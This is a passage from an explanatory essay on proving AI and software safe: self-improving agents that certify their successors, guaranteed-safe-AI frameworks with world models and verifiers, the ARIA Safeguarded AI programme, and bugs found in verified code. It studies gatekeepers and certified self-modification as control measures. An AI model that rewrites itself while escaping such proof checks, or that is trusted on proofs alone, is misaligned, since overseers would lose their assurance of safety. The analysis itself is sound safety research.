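Systems in use today mostly test their changes. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) lists several language-model agents that rewrite their own code and keep the versions that score well, and notes that higher scores alone do not establish safety. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes this approach more rigorous by limiting the total chance of error and giving each test a share of it. For example, the first update might have a 0.5% chance of wrongly passing, the second 0.25%, the third 0.125% and so on. If each test is valid, the chance of ever accepting an update that is not an improvement is then at most 1%,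 however many updates there are. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because nobody proves anything about the successor's proofs. But "improvement" means a better average on a chosen measure, and a version with a better average can still cause an occasional double dose.

### When the successor only has to be harmless

For a Π1 safety claim, most of the obstacle disappears if the old version asks for something slightly different. Instead of proving that the new version is safe, it can prove that the new version follows this rule:

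- It takes an action only after checking a valid T-proof that the action is safe.
- It installs a new version only after checking a valid T-proof that the new version follows this rule.

The rule refers to itself, which Gödel's methods for building self-referential sentences allow. "This version follows the rule" is Π1, because a computer can check any single step of a run. An ordinary invariant can also prove this kind of claim, since the claim concerns only what the code checks before it acts.

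If T is consistent and proves that the first version follows the rule, the whole line of versions is safe:

1. "The first version follows the rule" is a Π1 theorem of T, so it is true.
2. Every version it installs comes with a valid T-proof that the new version follows the rule. This is also Π1, so it is also true. The same reasoning applies to each later version.
3. Every action by any version comes with a valid T-proof that the action is safe. If "safe" means that no violation ever results, this is Π1 too, so the action is safe.

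All the versions use the same theory, T, and the argument assumes only that T is consistent, which anyone relying on T's safety proofs already assumes. T with the added axiom "T is consistent" can prove every version safe, so this one axiom is enough for any number of generations. The versions themselves don't need to prove the axiom, which they couldn't do within T.

Fallenstein and Kumar describe a stricter version of this design, in which no update may change the replacement mechanism. People then have to establish only once that the proof checker is sound and that its theory can be trusted. The rule above, by contrast, lets a new version rewrite its checker, as long as T proves that the new checker accepts only valid T-proofs.

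If the original checker stays in control of the pump's motor, even less is necessary. The successor sends each proposed action to the checker with a certificate. It can find both by any method, even by reasoning in an inconsistent theory, because the checker checks only the certificate. A separate countdown gate like the earlier one is enough to enforce the spacing of doses, whatever theory the successor uses.

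### Beyond rules and certificates

Both the rule and the certificates require an actual proof. Weaver points out that a machine may be able to show that a proof exists when the proof itself is too long to write out. "There is a proof" is a Σ1 claim, so acting on it requires Σ1-soundness. A pump that follows the rule would not act on that claim alone, even if the action were safe.

The rule also ties every version to T. Milawa, a proof assistant that Fallenstein and Kumar discuss, does let a user replace its entire proof checker after proving that everything the new checker accepts was already provable with the old one. This is a Π2 claim, since it has the form "for every proof in the new system, there is a proof of the same statement in the old one", so trusting it requires Σ1-soundness. The new checker may be faster, but it can't prove anything new. If a successor needs a stronger axiom,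 people have to decide whether to accept it.

Harmlessness also does not ensure that the pump works. Suppose a patient presses the button and each version of the software, instead of delivering the dose, installs an improved version to handle the request. Every version could follow the rule, yet the patient would never get the painkiller. A deadline would prevent this by turning "the dose eventually comes" into a Π1 claim.

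A proof that an action is safe depends on assumptions about the patient, the drug and the sensors. If a pharmacist switches to a drug twice as strong and nobody updates the model, every version of the agent will keep producing valid certificates for doses that are too large. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because both start from assumed probabilities for observations and for the reliability of memory. This objection is fair for an agent that must estimate such probabilities, but proofs can still rule out errors in the code.

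## Proposals for guaranteed safe AI

The proofs about the pump cover its software and take the patient, the drug and the sensors as given. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI would include more of a system's surroundings in the theorem. Someone would write a mathematical model of the part of the world that an AI system affects, define harm in terms of that model, and prove that the system is very unlikely to cause it.

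Proving that an AI system is safe is much harder than proving something about a countdown, but rarely because of the axioms. Most of the claims that the proposals call for are Π1, or become Π1 or simpler once someone adds a number such as a deadline. The hard part is getting the model and the definition of harm right.

### What the proposals ask for

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework with three parts. A world model gives the possible results of each action. A safety specification assigns the AI system's behaviour in that model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of harm. A verifier computes or bounds this number and ideally produces a certificate.

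The world model can return a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, which is useful when the probabilities are unknown. For example, a model of a hospital might list several things a nurse could do without assigning them probabilities. The proof then has to cover all of them.

Verifiers range from a few improvised tests to a formal proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them on a scale from 0 to 10. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. They consider level 9 enough when there is a formal proof, because people then only need to understand the program that checks the proof.

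Their definition doesn't name a theory for the proofs. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want powerful hardware to run only code that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. They refer to ZFC, and mention a 300-line Metamath checker to show how simple proof checking can be.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only safe option. Gödel's completeness theorem states that anything true in every structure satisfying a theory's axioms has a proof. From this and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. The theorem doesn't establish this. If ZFC can't prove a program safe, the program commits a violation in some structure satisfying ZFC's axioms, but the violation may come only at one of the "infinite" step numbers that such structures can contain. The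 conclusion is still correct for a machine with finitely many states, but for a simpler reason. If the machine is safe, checking every state proves it. That proof may be far too long for anyone to produce, so failing to find one doesn't show that the machine is unsafe.

*Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds tools for proofs of this kind. David Dalrymple led it at first, and the original plan was to show that powerful AI could do useful work behind a "gatekeeper" that requires mathematical guarantees. Ammann writes in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the plan changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building general tools, and its applications now focus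 on cybersecurity. In an interview about the change, ARIA (2025) said the programme expected many of the planned capabilities to arrive by default.

The programme runs until the end of 2027. One of its teams has built a library of mathematical models of drug supply chains, after interviewing more than 80 people in the industry. In mid-2026 ARIA invited teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to attack them.

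### The form of a bound on harm

Suppose a hospital models a patient on the pump as follows. In any hour, the patient is in condition A or condition B, and nobody can say how likely each is. In condition A, the chance of harm during the hour is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that treatment ends safely is 1 in 10. In condition B, these chances are 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 50. If neither happens, treatment continues for another hour. The hospital wants a proof that the total probability of harm is at most 2.5%, however the patient's condition changes.

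This claim is about all infinite sequences of conditions, but it is equivalent to a Π1 statement: "for every n, none of the 2ⁿ possible sequences of conditions over n hours gives a probability above 2.5%". The two are equivalent because, as with the program that flips coins, a total above 2.5% would show up within some finite number of hours. The second statement is Π1 because, for each n, a computer can calculate the probability for all 2ⁿ sequences.

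The certificate is the number v = 0.025. Checking it involves adding the chance of harm in one hour to the product of v and the chance of continuing.

| Condition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 + 0.899 × 0.025 | 0.023475 |
| B | 0.0005 + 0.9795 × 0.025 | 0.0249875 |

Neither result is above v. So if the chance of harm within n hours is at most v, the chance within n + 1 hours is also at most v. The chance within 0 hours is 0, so by induction the chance is at most v for any number of hours. Primitive recursive arithmetic is enough for this proof. Condition B is the more dangerous one, despite its lower hourly risk, because treatment lasts longer.

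Tools for larger models already exist. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) presents certificates for Markov decision processes, models that combine choices with chance. Its checker has a soundness proof in Isabelle/HOL, whose logic is weaker than ZFC.

The same argument covers claims about every possible controller, as long as the controller chooses among finitely many actions at each step. The controller's choices only increase the number of possibilities for each n.

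Continuous models often stay within Π1 too. Suppose the model tracks the drug's concentration in the blood as a real number, and a program can approximate the highest concentration in the first n hours over a bounded range of starting values. Then "the highest concentration is at most the limit" is Π1, like the bounds on computable probabilities. Ammann wants to go further and allow any σ-compact state space, roughly one that a sequence of bounded pieces can cover. For example, the intervals from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2 and so on cover the whole number line. If a program can list the pieces and do the calculation for each, covering every piece only adds another "for every number" to the claim, so it remains Π1.

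Abrupt switches in a model are a problem for programs that work only with approximations. If the model stops the drug when blood pressure falls below exactly 80, such a program may never determine which side of 80 the pressure is on. An engineer can avoid this by proving the claim both for stopping the drug and for continuing it whenever the pressure is close to 80.

Whether a safe policy exists can depend on set theory. Dalrymple and colleagues let world states and observations come from any set, and let a policy be any function from past observations and actions to probabilities for the next action. These definitions are broad enough to include estimating the maximum, the learning problem that ZFC can't settle, if harm means that the learner's finite set captures too little of the probability. Actual controllers don't face this problem, because their sensors report only finitely many digits.

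### Claims that need an explicit number

Some claims in the proposals are not Π1 as stated. Tegmark and Omohundro ask for proofs that bad outcomes have probabilities "below specified limits", which, taken literally, is a strict bound. According to *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015), deciding upper bounds on a program's expected outcome is as hard as deciding any Σ2 statement. This result must concern strict bounds, because the claim that an expected outcome is "at most" some value is Π1.

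Ammann's example of a specification compares the probability of harm with what it would be if the system did nothing. Suppose the pump may add at most one in a million to an untreated patient's risk, with no time limit on either risk. A calculation up to a given date gives only a lower bound on each risk. If the pump's risk looks too high by then, the untreated patient's risk may still rise enough later to satisfy the specification, and nobody can say in advance how long to wait. The claim is therefore Π2, and trusting a proof of it requires Σ1-soundness. Comparing the two risks over ten years would require only a finite calculation.

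Claims about every possible course of events can even go beyond arithmetic. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (Majumdar, 2023) considers programs in which some choices are random and a "scheduler" makes the others, and examines whether the expected running time is finite for every scheduler.

For example, a program flips a coin each round and stops at the first head. After a tail in round n, the scheduler may force the program to run for 4ⁿ more steps and then stop. The chance of n tails in a row is 1/2ⁿ, so a scheduler that always intervenes in round n adds 4ⁿ/2ⁿ = 2ⁿ steps to the expected time. The expected time is finite for each n, but no single bound holds for every n.

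Majumdar shows that the general question is Π¹₁-complete, so it involves quantifying over infinite objects, and no statement about numbers alone can replace it in every case. The paper's proof rule uses infinite ordinals, as the proof about Goodstein sequences does. By Shoenfield's theorem, the continuum hypothesis still does not affect which of these claims are true.

| Claim about a model | Form | With an explicit number |
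|---|---|---|
| Harm has a probability below ε | Σ2 | At most ε: Π1 |
| Harm is no likelier than if the system did nothing | Π2 | Over ten years: a finite calculation |
| The program finishes with probability 1 | Π2 | Within 1,000 steps, with probability at least 99%: a finite calculation |
| The expected running time is finite for every scheduler | Π¹₁ | At most 1,000 steps: Π1 |

A true claim may lack a proof in a given theory. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (2024) gives rules that can establish every true claim of the kinds it covers, provided one can prove the arithmetical statements the rules require. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no single theory proves all true arithmetical statements.

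### Faults in software that has a proof

Experience with verified software suggests which assumptions fail in practice. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an experiment from April 2026 on lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that left every file unchanged, so it can't be the whole specification.

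The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that the testing agent, a version of Claude, would not know the code had been proved correct. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of altered inputs. More than 105 million runs revealed two faults, but no memory errors in the library's own code.

One bug was in the code that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file could list its contents as several exabytes of data. The program tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure, and crashed.

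The other was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, but 64-bit arithmetic starts again from 0 at 2⁶⁴. When n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came out as 23. The program could then write far more than 23 bytes into the reserved space and overwrite other data.

Different axioms would not have prevented either fault. In Rocq or Isabelle/HOL, the archive reader would still have had no specification. Another proof assistant would have used a different runtime, which might have avoided this overflow but could have had its own errors.

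CompCert shows a similar pattern. According to the lean-zip post, Yang and colleagues tested compilers in 2011 and found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

Verified software can also withstand deliberate attacks. Ammann mentions an American research programme in which attackers repeatedly tested real systems, including a manned helicopter, that contained verified components such as the operating-system kernel seL4. The verified components held up. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

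The faults in these cases were in code without a proof, in the runtime and in hardware, and none came from a false or inconsistent axiom. However, the cases are not a random sample, and fuzzers find crashes much more easily than they find wrong specifications.

### The argument about world models

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, thinks some papers overstate what formal methods can do, though he does not oppose them. One of his objections is that even a small language model has billions of weights, far more than verifiers can usefully handle. Another is that if verification relies on a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people list the dangers they are worried about and analyse them directly.

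His main example is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should require a proof of safety before they operate. Biologists still don't know what much of human DNA and RNA does, so nobody could write the model needed to prove that a new sequence is harmless to people. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty when they note that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

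Proponents can reply that a narrower claim would still be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the machine checks every order against a list of banned sequences and refuses any match, the claim that it never makes a listed sequence is Π1 and has an easy invariant. However, exact matching would miss a pathogen with one letter changed. Most of the protection therefore depends on what counts as a match, which is a question for biologists.

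Tegmark and Omohundro expect deployed systems to consist mostly of ordinary code, rather than large networks, with AI writing the code or extracting it from trained networks. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Dalrymple and colleagues propose avoiding part of the problem by specifying the whole system instead of the network. Engineers can define a collision, for example, without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

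The framework can also include doubts about the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee that holds in the model for n steps holds in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the chance of error is one in a million per minute. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the guarantee for a year is

(1 − 0.000001)⁵²⁵'⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.59

The real probability of safety may be much higher, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But even a flawless proof in the best available theory can't guarantee a probability above 59%.

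Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument seems weak, because a model good enough for an attacker to find one plan that works may be useless for proving safety, which requires ruling out every such plan.

The better reply from proponents of guaranteed safe AI is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. The assumptions in threat modelling are often harder to find. But a buyer still can't tell from a formal model whether their machine matches the one in the proof, and Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems.

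Proponents were largely right that AI would make proofs easier to produce, as CompCert's move to Lean shows. Ammann now expects that we will mostly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them, which is close to what critics have said all along.

### What a careful verifier could require

A regulator that has to judge a supplier's proof that a new pump is safe could start by fixing the permitted axioms before the supplier writes the proof. Kang and Kim point out that anyone who can choose the theory after seeing a statement can prove it by adding it as an axiom. Fixing the axioms takes almost no extra work, because proof assistants can list the axioms that a theorem uses. It does rule out some shortcuts, such as trusting the result of compiled code, so some proofs will take longer to check.

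Independent proof checkers take little compute to run, though the regulator has to obtain the complete stored proof and keep the checkers up to date. It is reasonable to require an independent check of any proof from an untrusted source, including most proofs by AI systems.

A proof in a second foundation can take a lot of work, as it did for CompCert, and it gives experts a second set of definitions to read. For a Π1 claim, the new foundation protects only against an inconsistency in the old one, and such an inconsistency is unlikely. Most of the benefit comes from the second kernel and from having people review the definitions again.

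Repeating a proof in another system takes much less work when the claim has a small certificate. For the hospital's proof, an engineer would restate the model and check two inequalities, without repeating the search that found v. A regulator could sensibly require this for critical claims with small certificates, but it would be hard to justify for an entire compiler.

Human review of the statements is the most demanding requirement, and the need for it grows as proofs become easier to produce. Kang and Kim report that OpenAI's October 2026 release contained about 700 mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and that the catalogue of formal statements was marked as unchecked. In *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) call this kind of review validation, which means checking whether people built the right system. Only verification, which means checking whether they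 built the system correctly, can be left to a kernel.

Besides reading the specification, reviewers can try it on systems they know to be bad, such as a compressor that does nothing or a pump that never delivers a dose. If the specification accepts one of these, it needs another clause. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems look for cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. People can then judge a concrete case, which is easier than judging a page of formulas. This work takes the time of people who understand both the formal language and the hospital, and there are few of them.

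An error in the formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues shows why this work is necessary. The definition allows a verifier to keep improving its estimate of the safety score. Each estimate is a set of possible values, which should shrink as the verifier learns more. The printed condition reverses the inclusion, so the sets can only stay the same or grow. A verifier that began with "between 0 and 0.01" and ended with "between 0 and 1" would satisfy it. The paper has seventeen authors, including several leading experts in formal methods, and a proof assistant would accept the definition as written.
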